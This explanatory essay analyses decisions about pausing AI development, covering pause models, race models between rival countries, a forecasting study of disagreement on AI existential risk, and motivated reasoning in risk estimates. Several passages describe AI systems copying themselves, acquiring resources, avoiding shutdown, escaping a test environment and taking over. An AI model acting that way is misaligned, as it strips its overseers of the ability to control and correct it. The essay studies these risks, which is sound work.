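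Bostrom's constant death rate of 1/40 looks too high for short waits. It means that 2.5% of people, or about 200 million, die each year, but he also gives a figure of 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 62 million a year. The constant rate produces the right average lifespan by having too many people die early, so it makes the first years of waiting look about three times as deadly as they are. With the actual death rate, someone in the top left cell of the table should wait for a time instead of launching at once. People can correct this factual input without changing their view of whose lives count.

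### What the surgery comparison leaves out

Bostrom leaves the interests of possible future generations to later work and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, when researchers can study it directly. In his later models, the best choice is therefore often to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

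He also lists ways a pause could go wrong. Development might move to less scrupulous countries or into military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. All of these raise p′ in the formula. A temporary pause might also become a permanent ban, which raises c.

The possibility of a permanent ban matters most to people like Farah, who put the loss from delay at a millionth of the value of a good outcome. That figure assumes that the pause will end. If she sees a 1% chance that it never will, and thinks a permanent ban would forfeit all of that value, her expected loss rises to about 1%. She would still favour a pause, because with her credences it is worth up to 5.9%. Someone with her values but Greg's credences gains so little from a pause that they would switch to opposing it if they put the chance of a permanent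 ban above roughly 1 in 3,300.

Another item on Bostrom's list, a control apparatus that pushes the world towards totalitarianism, fits neither p′ nor c very well. This outcome would need its own utility between 0 and 1, and people who agree about its probability might assign it very different utilities.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accepts that superintelligence could extend lives radically but objects to almost everything Bostrom counts as a value. He cares about future generations, whom the calculation ignores. He also complains that Bostrom mostly measures people's well-being rather than what they want. He expects that most ordinary people, if asked what risk of being killed by AI they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd and would not name even 1%.

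He offers no survey to support this, but an example shows how it affects the calculation. Suppose someone agrees with Bostrom about every medical and technical fact but thinks a world that never builds superintelligence would be 90% as good as one where it goes well, because humanity would carry on and their descendants would have good lives. Never launching then gives up only 10% of the value of a good outcome, so their break-even probability is 10% instead of 97%.

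Häggström also complains that Bostrom does not mention consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before developers take such a risk. Howard raised this objection too, and changing p, p′ or c cannot answer it because it concerns who is entitled to decide.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) imagine a benevolent planner who can accept some risk of extinction from AI in exchange for much faster economic growth. The planner would spend a great deal to reduce the risk, and might refuse to develop the AI if the risk could not be brought to zero. Growiec and Prettner find that this result is overturned only if well-being at any one moment can rise without limit as people get richer, an assumption they can make without changing their growth forecasts. If lives stay the same length and well-being can never exceed twice its present level,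 for example, even infinite wealth cannot justify more than a 50% risk of losing everything. Without a ceiling on well-being, enough wealth can outweigh almost any risk, and evidence about economic growth will not reveal whether such a ceiling exists.

### How much safety a pause buys

Bostrom's table takes the rate of safety progress as known, but *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), makes it the main unknown. The paper models the period between the first AI that can fully automate software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, both of which are judgements by the AI Futures Project.

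In this model, a developer divides its computing power among customers, research on new capabilities and research on safety. Each month that an AI model is in use adds some danger, depending on the model's ability, and so does each step up to a stronger one. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, so by itself it adds exposure to existing models without making the steps safer. It reduces risk when the extra time goes to safety research that makes later models less dangerous.

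Gan assumes that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger. He chose this figure so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. The 40% is the AI Futures Project's estimate for a different policy, a government cap on each company's risk. The 8.3% is a judgement, and Gan says that nobody has measured how much danger safety research removes.

If the developer also moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety during those 12 months, the risk falls to 15%. In the pause formula, p is 0.75 and p′ is 0.15, so the pause would be worth up to 71% of a good outcome's value. At Bostrom's death rates, a one-year wait would lose about 2.5%. Anyone who believed these probabilities would favour the pause whether they held Greg's values or Farah's.

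The answer changes if safety research achieves nothing. Gan considers a rule that limits capability research so that development takes 30 months instead of 18. If safety research is useless, this pause raises the risk from 75% to about 80%. The largest loss of value from delay that would justify the pause is then about −28%, meaning that a good outcome would have to be at least 28% better for arriving late. The pause would be a mistake even if delay did no harm, and Greg and Farah would both reject it. When a pause raises risk, most disagreements about the value of delay don't change the decision.

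Timing affects this as well. For a short pause, after which the developer resumes the same path at the same pace, Gan gives the value of each month as

mA − w,

where m is the share of later danger that a month of research removes, A is the danger still ahead and w is the danger of keeping the current model in use for that month. At the start, A is 1.386 and w is only 0.002, so research would need to be just a fiftieth as productive as Gan assumes for the pause to lower risk. By month 16, the current model is so dangerous, and so little lies ahead, that a pause raises risk even at his assumed rate. Someone who is fairly pessimistic about safety research could therefore support an early pause and oppose a late one without being inconsistent.

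If developers' computing power keeps growing during a pause, they can pass through the later, more dangerous levels more quickly afterwards. With this growth, a 12-month pause at the start of Gan's scenario lowers the risk by almost 5 percentage points, even if researchers learn nothing during it. The same pause raises the risk if it begins after about month 13. This result assumes that each step is no more dangerous when developers take it quickly. People who worry about an explosive catch-up after a pause reject that assumption.

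Gan prefers an early pause and Bostrom a late one. Much of this apparent conflict is about whether lessons from weaker models still work on stronger ones. Gan's main scenario assumes that they do. If he instead assumes that half of this knowledge becomes obsolete and that research on the strongest models is three times as productive, the best time to start the pause moves from immediately to about month 9. Even then, starting at month 9 reduces the risk by only 3 percentage points more than starting immediately. Researchers can already test whether safety methods developed on one generation of models still work on the next.

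Gan does not convert risk into money or lost services, so readers have to decide for themselves how much a reduction in risk is worth. At his assumed productivity, one policy leaves a 2% risk of catastrophe, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. Another leaves an 8% risk, and customers lose 4.1%. Two people who accept every equation in the model could still choose different policies because they disagree about whether lowering the risk by 6 percentage points is worth the greater loss of services.

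### Rival countries

A single developer's p′ can differ from the world's. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a rival country that starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the rival needs about 12 months to catch up. While the rival keeps racing, two of the rules that Gan tests lower the leader's own risk of causing a catastrophe but raise the world's risk. Both slow the leader late in development, when the rival can catch up and build highly capable systems too. An official who counts only accidents at home could recommend one of these rules, and a colleague who counts accidents anywhere could oppose it. If a catastrophe abroad would also kill people at home, the first official is using the wrong probability, even if the dispute looks like one about values.

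Other models focus on how bad losing control would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. Winning without a catastrophe has a utility of 1, and a catastrophe has a utility of −C. In the most competitive version, losing without a catastrophe has a utility of 0. Racing improves a country's chance of winning, but a racing country that wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time.

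Take two evenly matched countries that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible. With the paper's equations and one of its settings for uncertainty, the choice depends on C as follows:

| Cost of losing control (C) | Each country's best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Race, whatever the other does |
| Between 1.6 and 8.9 | Pause if the other pauses, race if it races |
| Above 8.9 | Pause, whatever the other does |

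Two governments that share the 15% estimate could still disagree about a moratorium if one sets C at 1 and the other at 10. If C is in the middle range, a government's decision also depends on what it expects its rival to do. President Trump's remark that whoever wins with AI wins would fit a low C, or equally well a middling C if he expects China to race.

Roussel and colleagues say the key variable is how bad losing control would be, partly because of how they built their model. They fix the probability of catastrophe from racing at 15% and vary the utility, so differences in values will inevitably look important. Gan varies a belief about safety research and leaves values to the reader, so beliefs look decisive in his work. The race model doesn't allow a simple swap of beliefs, because the same number determines both how dangerous racing is and how much speed it gains. Lowering the risk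 to 5% raises the lower threshold in the table from 1.6 to 2.9 but reduces the upper one from 8.9 to 5.2, because racing then gives less of an advantage.

The same paper, a preprint with two authors from the Future of Life Institute, argues that governments increasingly see losing control as costly. As evidence, it cites a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity and another in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about extinction. But people may give these answers because they now think catastrophe is more likely, not because they now think it would be worse. Almost everyone already agrees that extinction would be bad. If the polls reflect rising probabilities, they support changing the 15% but give little reason to change C.

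## What people who disagree about AI risk have been asked, and what they answered

Survey respondents get perhaps a minute per question, which is too little to find out why they disagree. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people with opposing views on AI to argue for eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) calls the format an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents practise stating each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. An article on the study appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. The final medians of the study's two groups were 0.12% and 20%, the figures used for Greg and Farah in the calculations above.

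### The tournament of 2022

The Institute had already tried once to get people to agree, through the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 people forecast the risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, with rewards for accuracy and persuasive arguments. Some were experts in one of these fields, and others were *superforecasters*, generalists with an excellent record on questions that resolve within a year or two.

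The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Neither group changed its estimates much after months of discussion.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall, so their records do not show which group to believe. Both groups predicted too late a date on at least one AI question. The experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters expected it in 2035, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025.

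### Eight weeks of argument

For the follow-up, the researchers recruited 11 sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the researchers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of them. The researchers chose the two groups because they disagreed, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much experts in general disagree.

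Everyone forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either fewer than a million people are alive or the world economy is smaller than $1 trillion a year.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Median forecast at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
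| Median forecast at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The arguments did little to produce the small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. The study began only weeks after that release, so the same people might give different forecasts in late 2026.

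The groups also understood each other. In a final survey, each side summarised the other's best arguments much as the other side put them. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%.

The two groups disagreed about what would happen next. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and thought even a hostile AI would find it very hard to kill everyone. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species had often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did to large mammals on most continents. They also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems.

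### How the study scored a crux

Participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them questions that would have an answer by 2030. The researchers collected ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and longer ones on four. For each question, a participant gave the probability that the event would happen and the probability of existential catastrophe if it did. The researchers used these answers and the participant's overall forecast to calculate the probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen.

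A good crux has to be reasonably likely as well as important. The median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1.3% if an AI killed large numbers of people in two separate, escalating incidents, but the median sceptic put the chance of this happening by 2030 at only 0.25%. Few sceptics could therefore expect to learn much by waiting to see whether it happens.

The question that brought the groups closest together was whether evaluators would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the wild. The evaluators could be ARC Evals, now known as METR, or any group with similar aims. The researchers illustrate the scoring with a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

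| | Blake | Yael | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence that evaluators will find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe, current forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if evaluators find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The researchers combined the two credences in the first row into one of about 22% by taking the geometric mean of the odds. Weighting the last two gaps by this figure gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than the current gap. On the study's logarithmic measure, the reduction is 5.35%, which was among the best results for any question in the study.

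Yael and Blake would even disagree about the size of that reduction. The expected gap is still 22.7 points by Yael's credences, because nobody can coherently expect new evidence to lower their own forecast on average. It is about 20.9 points by Blake's, since he thinks it more likely that the evaluators will find nothing and Yael will relax. If they had agreed on the chance of the finding, neither could have expected the gap in percentage points to shrink. A crux can be expected to narrow a disagreement only if the people involved already disagree about how it will turn out, in which case the result will surprise at least one of them.

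Most of the expected convergence comes from the case in which evaluators don't find the abilities. The median concerned participant would then lower their estimate of the risk from 25% to about 23%. The median sceptic would raise theirs tenfold if evaluators did find the abilities, but gave that a 1% chance.

OpenAI's agents showed part of what the question describes when they escaped their test environment in July 2026, but an escape does not show that models can acquire resources and resist shutdown. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the forum LessWrong found several of the question's definitions confusing and thought one criterion was much harder to meet than the others, so participants may have had somewhat different events in mind.

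The groups learned less from many other questions than the researchers had hoped. For example, if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, ten of the 22 participants would think catastrophe more likely, eight would think it less likely, and four would not change their minds. Some saw such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it.

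For each group, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. This question was therefore likely to push the groups further apart. It concerned whose judgement to trust, which evidence about AI itself may not settle.

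### Probabilities without utilities

The researchers asked participants how likely they thought a catastrophe was, but not what they would give up to prevent one, so the forecasts do not show who would support a pause. This is easy to forget because the groups were labelled "sceptics" and "concerned". One sceptic remarked that a 1% risk is a high risk. Another participant saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% chance that AI would kill 60% of humanity and a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". The median forecast for nearly the same event was 1% among sceptics and 32% among concerned participants.

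The participant who made this remark must think that 1% is already above the break-even probability for whatever policies they had in mind. That can be true of some policies but not all. Suppose that a policy would halve the risk, and that the death of 60% of humanity has a utility of 0. By the pause formula, the policy is worth adopting if it reduces the value of a good outcome by less than 0.5% when the risk is 1%, or by less than 14% when the risk is 25%. At either level of risk, people should accept safety tests that reduce that value by 0.1% and reject a policy that reduces it by 20%. If the reduction is between 0.5% and 14%, they should accept the policy at a risk of 25% but not at 1%. A pause of two and a half years reduces the value by about 2% for someone who counts only the people now alive, so on those values the participant would be wrong to say that the two forecasts call for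 the same response.

Answers to one of the ten-minute questions come close to providing the probabilities needed to decide on a pause. The question concerned an enforced international agreement, by 2030, to stop AI capabilities research for at least six months. The median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe at 9% with such an agreement and 21.75% without one. The median sceptic put it at 0.09% with an agreement and 0.10% without one.

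If these answers could serve as p′ and p, the concerned group should accept any pause that reduces the value of a good outcome by less than 14%, and the sceptics any pause that reduces it by less than 0.01%. For someone who counts only people now alive, a six-month pause reduces that value by about 0.4%, so with those values the concerned group would pause and the sceptics would not. With Farah's values, the reduction is about one part in five million, and both groups would pause.

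But Rosenberg and colleagues warn that answers like these do not measure what an event would cause. Most participants seem to have forecast what the world would be like if the event had happened, including whatever had led to it. In a world with an enforced agreement, for example, governments would already have learned to cooperate over AI, which could lower the risk even if the pause itself achieved nothing. To find p′, an interviewer would have to ask how much a pause would change the risk with everything else held fixed.

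Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, also doesn't establish what values the respondents hold. In it, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Whether someone should be concerned depends on how likely the catastrophe is and on how small a chance is worth worrying about, so a person could agree whether they put the probability at 0.12% or 20%.

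Field found that the experts fell into two clusters, one that regarded AI as a controllable tool and one that regarded it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

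Unfamiliarity with the arguments may therefore explain part of the disagreement in a broader sample of experts, although people who find a worry silly also have little reason to read about it. Unfamiliarity explains much less of the disagreement among the Institute's participants, who had spent weeks on those arguments and could repeat them.

### Which catastrophe?

People can also seem to disagree because they are answering different questions. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the speakers' premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Two people comparing P(doom)s can easily overlook their definitions, which can bring values into what looks like a plain probability.

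The Institute deliberately defined existential catastrophe narrowly. The definition excluded a permanent human dictatorship, as well as an AI takeover that kept eight billion people comfortable. One concerned participant lowered their forecast after moving some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that would not count as one. That person had not become more confident that people would stay in charge, but readers cannot tell this from the group's median.

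At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. The set included extinction, the loss of half the human population and average well-being below 4 out of 10. Both groups thought such an outcome fairly likely but expected it at different times.

| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
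| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't have to add up to 100%. The last row implies a total risk of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics, a far smaller difference than between 20% and 0.12%.

How much the groups disagree therefore depends on which of these numbers matters to the person asking. Their forecasts are still far apart in the first row, which matters most to someone who cares mainly about people alive today. They nearly agree on the total, which is more relevant to someone who cares equally about every generation for the next few million years and may not mind much whether disaster comes in 2090 or 2590.

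The wider set also combines very different futures into one event. People in a few of the world's unhappiest countries already rate their lives below 4 out of 10. A world where everyone felt that way would be terrible, but most people would probably still prefer it to extinction. Forecasts for the separate outcomes show where the groups differ. The median forecast for extinction caused intentionally by an AI by 2100 was 12% among the concerned and 0.02% among the sceptics. For a large fall in well-being because people misuse AI, the median was 2% among the concerned and 4% among the sceptics. Giving both outcomes the same weight makes the groups look more alike than they would to someone who thinks extinction is much worse.

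The participants also said when they expected AI to displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the sceptics. Some participants did not consider this displacement a bad outcome, and the Forecasting Research Institute later acknowledged that its definition of an AI takeover may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad.

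In April 2023, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published separate probabilities for several outcomes in "My views on 'doom'". He described them as best guesses.

| Outcome | Christiano's probability in 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI systems take over, whether humans or earlier AI systems built them | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of the building of powerful AI | 20% |
| Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within those ten years | 46% |

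Takeover accounts for 11 of the 20 percentage points in the second row, so Christiano thought about half of all takeovers would leave most people alive. The 46% is the sum of 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death from other causes, such as a more destructive war, and 15% for other permanent mistakes, such as a lasting dystopia or unwise commitments. A journalist could have reported 20%, 22% or 46% as his P(doom) without misquoting him.

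The third row depends on values in a way the second does not. One could in principle check whether most people had died, but deciding whether humanity had messed up its future requires a view about which futures are good enough. Someone could accept all of Christiano's expectations about what will happen and still report less than 46%, because they considered some of the takeovers harmless or some of the commitments wise.

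The best-known surveys of AI researchers have the same difficulty. AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. It asked for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. Respondents had to judge for themselves which kinds of disempowerment are as severe as extinction, and the survey did not record those judgments.

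Another group of respondents gave a median of 10% when asked about the same outcome caused specifically by human inability to control AI, although that is only one way AI could cause it. Wording can change the general public's answers much more than this.

The survey also asked researchers to divide their probability among five long-run outcomes of human-level AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". Each answer depends on both what the researcher expects to happen and how good or bad they think it would be, but analysts see only the combined result.

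### Listing the outcomes and valuing each

Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential for *desirable* future development, because a future can be a disaster even if nobody dies. But a person's estimate of the probability of losing that potential depends partly on what they consider desirable. If an analyst treats the estimate as a pure belief and combines it with somebody else's utilities, the result mixes two people's values.

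Suppose Hana and Ivo agree on the probabilities of four futures and on how an international pause treaty would change those probabilities. They disagree only about how good life under AI rule would be. Hana thinks losing self-government would take away most of what makes the future worth having, while Ivo cares mostly about whether people are healthy and happy.

| Future | Probability now | Probability with treaty | Hana's utility | Ivo's utility |
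|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 5% | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| AI rules and people live in comfort | 15% | 5% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Permanent human dictatorship | 10% | 15% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| People govern themselves | 70% | 75% | 1 | 1 |

Suppose Hana and Ivo both call a future an existential catastrophe if it is worth less than half as much as self-government. Hana's P(doom) is then 30% and Ivo's is 15%. The treaty lowers hers to 25% and raises his to 20%. Hana and Ivo agree about the dangers of AI and about whether treaties work, but someone who heard only these numbers would conclude that they disagree about both, and might send them to read more evidence.

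The treaty raises Hana's expected utility from 0.735 to 0.785 and lowers Ivo's from 0.855 to 0.825, assuming the delay itself does no harm. Hana and Ivo have the same beliefs, so swapping those would change nothing, but swapping their values would reverse both choices. If an observer tried to swap their beliefs by giving Ivo Hana's P(doom) of 30%, he would appear more pessimistic when he had only adopted her opinion of AI rule.

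The way to separate probabilities from values is to describe each outcome in words that both sides would apply to the same futures, ask how likely it is, and only then ask how good it is. The Institute's survey of long-term outcomes followed most of this procedure. It collected separate forecasts for extinction by misuse, extinction by accident and several levels of well-being, but participants were not asked how good or bad each outcome would be.

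An interviewer could do that the way Anna valued her hip, by asking Ivo at what odds a gamble between self-government and extinction would be as good to him as guaranteed comfortable AI rule. Few people have considered such a gamble, so their first answers may be unstable, and an analyst would want to ask the question in several ways.

The descriptions need enough detail that people don't fill the gaps differently. "AI rules and people live in comfort" leaves open whether people could ever take back control, and whether the AI systems have experiences that matter morally. Hana might assign the outcome a higher utility if the arrangement were reversible, and Ivo might assign it a lower one if the systems suffered. Where an omitted detail would change someone's utility, the analyst should split the outcome in two and ask for a probability and a utility for each part. The list of outcomes soon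 grows long, and forecasters will have less evidence for each one.

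## How wishes and stakes change probability estimates

Asking about probabilities and values separately keeps them apart only if what people want does not affect what they believe. Suppose Ivo thinks comfortable AI rule is likely partly because he would enjoy living under it. Psychologists call this *motivated reasoning*, in which a wish for some conclusion affects how a person seeks or weighs evidence. An analyst who gives Hana Ivo's probabilities in a belief swap then also gives her some of his values. Checking Ivo's arithmetic will not reveal the bias, because biased probabilities can still add up to 100%.

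### How a wish enters a judgement

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if they succeed. The bias enters while they build the case. A student who wants to believe she will do well at university may remember more of her past successes than her failures, and work out a theory of why her personality suits academic work. Everything she remembers may be true, but she does not notice that with a different wish she would have remembered other things and might have justified the opposite conclusion.

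Wishes can also affect when people stop looking for evidence. Kunda cites the psychologist Arie Kruglanski, who describes reasoning as a process that people "freeze" sooner or later depending on their goals. Suppose half of all reports on some AI danger are reassuring. Someone who reads until they find a reassuring one, and gives up after three, will find one seven times out of eight. If they then forget the alarming reports they read, they will think the evidence is much more reassuring than it is.

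People may also hold unwelcome claims to a stricter standard. *Explanatory Judgment, Moral Offense and Value-Free Science* (Colombo, Bucher and Inbar, 2015) found that the moral offensiveness of a scientific hypothesis biased people's judgements of how well it explained the evidence. The bias remained after the researchers controlled for how likely people had thought the hypothesis was beforehand, and paying people to be accurate did not remove it.

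The wish to stay on good terms with friends and colleagues can also sway people's estimates. A researcher's private estimate of the risk from AI has almost no effect on whether a catastrophe happens, but it can greatly affect how their colleagues treat them. This is equally true whether those colleagues are all worried about AI or find the worry silly. Dan Kahan, who studies how group loyalties affect beliefs about risk, explains in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that goals can unconsciously steer slow, systematic analysis as well as gut reactions, and that expert scientists are at least sometimes prone to this.

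### Would-be parents and two childcare studies

In the 1970s, critics pointed out that the results of most experiments on motivated reasoning had another explanation. People might reject a finding because it conflicts with what they already believe, whether or not they dislike it. That can be sensible, since a surprising result is more likely to be a mistake. To show that wishes affect beliefs, an experimenter needs to compare people who have the same prior beliefs but want different things.

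Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, studied 36 people who expected to have children and believed that home care was better for a child than day care. Half planned to use day care anyway, so they had a reason to hope they were wrong. The other half planned to use only home care.

All participants read about two fictional studies that reached opposite conclusions about whether day care or home care was better for children. One study assigned children to a kind of care at random, and the other compared statistically matched groups. The researchers varied which study favoured which kind of care. Participants who planned to use day care thought better of whichever method had favoured day care. The others tended to prefer the method that had favoured home care, although that difference was only marginally significant.

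| Average belief (1 = day care far superior, 9 = home care far superior) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Planned to use day care | 7.72 | 4.89 |
| Planned to use home care | 7.89 | 7.17 |

After reading the same mixed evidence, the first group no longer thought home care was better, while the second group hardly changed its mind. A researcher who believes advanced AI is dangerous but has just accepted a job building it is in much the same position as the first group.

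The experiment had only about nine people for each combination of plan and study result. The researchers also could not assign people's plans at random. People who planned to use day care may have been less sure that home care was better, even though they chose similar numbers on the scale, and therefore easier to persuade.

### Do wishes change stated probabilities?

The parents judged the quality of studies, and nobody was going to check their answers. Forecasters know that events may prove them wrong, which could make them more careful. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) therefore reviewed the evidence on forecasts separately. It looked for a *desirability bias*, in which wanting an outcome makes people expect it more, and included only experiments that varied how desirable the outcome was.

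Many of these experiments used packs of cards. In the earliest, from 1951, children drew from packs after being told the proportion of picture cards. When only a tenth of the cards were pictures, nearly half the children expected to draw a picture if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them a point. The effect was much smaller in adults. In a 1953 version with undergraduates, 61% predicted a marked card when it would win points and 48% when it would lose them.

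Krizan and Windschitl combined the results of the experiments that reported enough detail:

| Setting | What participants gave | Samples | People | Average effect of wanting the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games of chance | Yes-or-no predictions | 12 | 841 | Odds ratio 2.26 |
| Games of chance | Probabilities or confidence | 9 | 286 | 0.01 standard deviations |
| Contests and other realistic events | Probabilities | 5 | 409 | 0.20 standard deviations |

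For example, if 60% of people predicted a card when they wanted it and 40% predicted it when they did not, the odds ratio would be about 2.26. Yet the same sort of wish had no measurable effect on the probabilities people stated. *The Desirability Bias In Predictions* attributes the difference to biased guessing: people often judge the chances realistically, but when they have to guess arbitrarily, they choose the outcome they want. This is a good reason for analysts to ask for a probability instead of asking whether something will happen.

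Still, wishes may bias forecasts of AI catastrophe more than they bias estimates in games of chance. People who know that half the cards are marked can answer 50%, which limits the influence of their wishes, but no such figure exists for AI. The realistic events in the last row are a closer comparison. For these, the average effect was small, but the results varied widely. In two experiments, researchers assigned people to arbitrary teams for a darts contest, and people rated their own players' chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than the other team did. In another experiment, participants stood to win $15 if a particular competitor won. Their estimates were biased only if they had first learned who won the opening round, which suggests that they needed some evidence to interpret in their favour.

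Wishful predictions can also persist despite experience and rewards for accuracy. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) followed sports fans through a season and found that they were as optimistic about their teams after four months as after four weeks. Simmons and Massey (2012) offered large rewards for accuracy, and fans were still much more likely than neutral observers to predict that the fans' team would win. Many fans also seemed to believe their predictions.

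### Fear can raise an estimate

An observer can't reliably guess the direction of someone's bias from their values. People who dread extinction may underestimate its probability because they want to believe it won't happen, but fear may also make the danger feel more likely, and people sometimes expect the worst to protect themselves from disappointment. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, list both the tendency to overestimate good outcomes and the tendency to be too cautious about bad ones.

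Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, proposed a single cause for overestimating the probability of both good and bad events: having a stake in an event makes people tense or excited, and they mistake this feeling for a sign that the event is likely. In four studies, the last of them with soccer fans, stakes raised estimates for both kinds of event. On this theory, caring intensely about extinction would lead someone to overestimate its probability, whether or not they find the thought comforting.

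De Molière and Harris tried to replicate Vosgerau's results in 2016 and could not, and when they pooled the data, the analysis favoured no effect. FORRT's replication database lists no other attempt in its entry for *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*. The failure counts against Vosgerau's explanation in particular. Other kinds of fear might still raise estimates, but his studies are not proof that they do.

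One person's wishes can also bias their estimate in different directions. A safety researcher does not want humanity to die out, but may want their career to have been worthwhile. An engineer at an AI company may hope that the product is safe and also enjoy thinking that it is powerful enough to be dangerous. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) points out that experts may also report a higher risk than they believe in, to avoid blame if something goes wrong. Knowing that someone has a stake in the answer is therefore not enough to tell which way to correct their estimate.

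Whether a person's probability estimate shifts up or down can also depend on what they have already decided to do. *Priors and Desires* presents a mathematical model of beliefs that respond to payoffs. In the model, an optimist may have several choices that each look best once made, while a pessimist may have none.

Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance that a new AI system would cause a catastrophe. If nobody launches the system, its dangers make no difference, so neither person's estimate changes. Once an optimist plans to launch it, their wish for success cuts their odds of catastrophe to a third of what the evidence supports, and their credence falls to 3.6%. If their break-even probability is 8%, they will be content with whichever plan they start from, because they think launching is too risky while they plan not to launch and safe enough once they plan to.

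A pessimist's fear instead triples the odds, raising their credence from 10% to 25% as soon as they plan to launch. If their break-even probability is 15%, they would abandon the plan, feel calmer, put the risk back at 10% and want to launch again. A value swap would mislead an analyst about either person, because it changes their utilities but assumes that their credences stay the same.

### How little is known about AI forecasts

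Very little research directly tests whether wishes or fears change people's forecasts about AI, though accusations of such bias are common. *Why They Disagree*, the working paper on podcast debates, reports that some speakers say researchers and institutions deny the danger because it is unsettling. Another speaker attributes talk of existential risk to men's anxiety about their status. These remarks show what each side thinks of the other, but they don't measure anyone's bias.

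*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) offers some indirect evidence about social pressure. The survey asked experts how soon computers might have minds and what they thought the median answer in their own group would be. On one question, experts in AI research and policy guessed on average that their group's median was 32%, when it was 50%. Professional pressure may discourage people from saying that digital minds could come soon, so their colleagues think the view is rarer than it is. Alternatively, the survey may have attracted people who expect digital minds early. Neither explanation implies that anyone's private estimate was biased.

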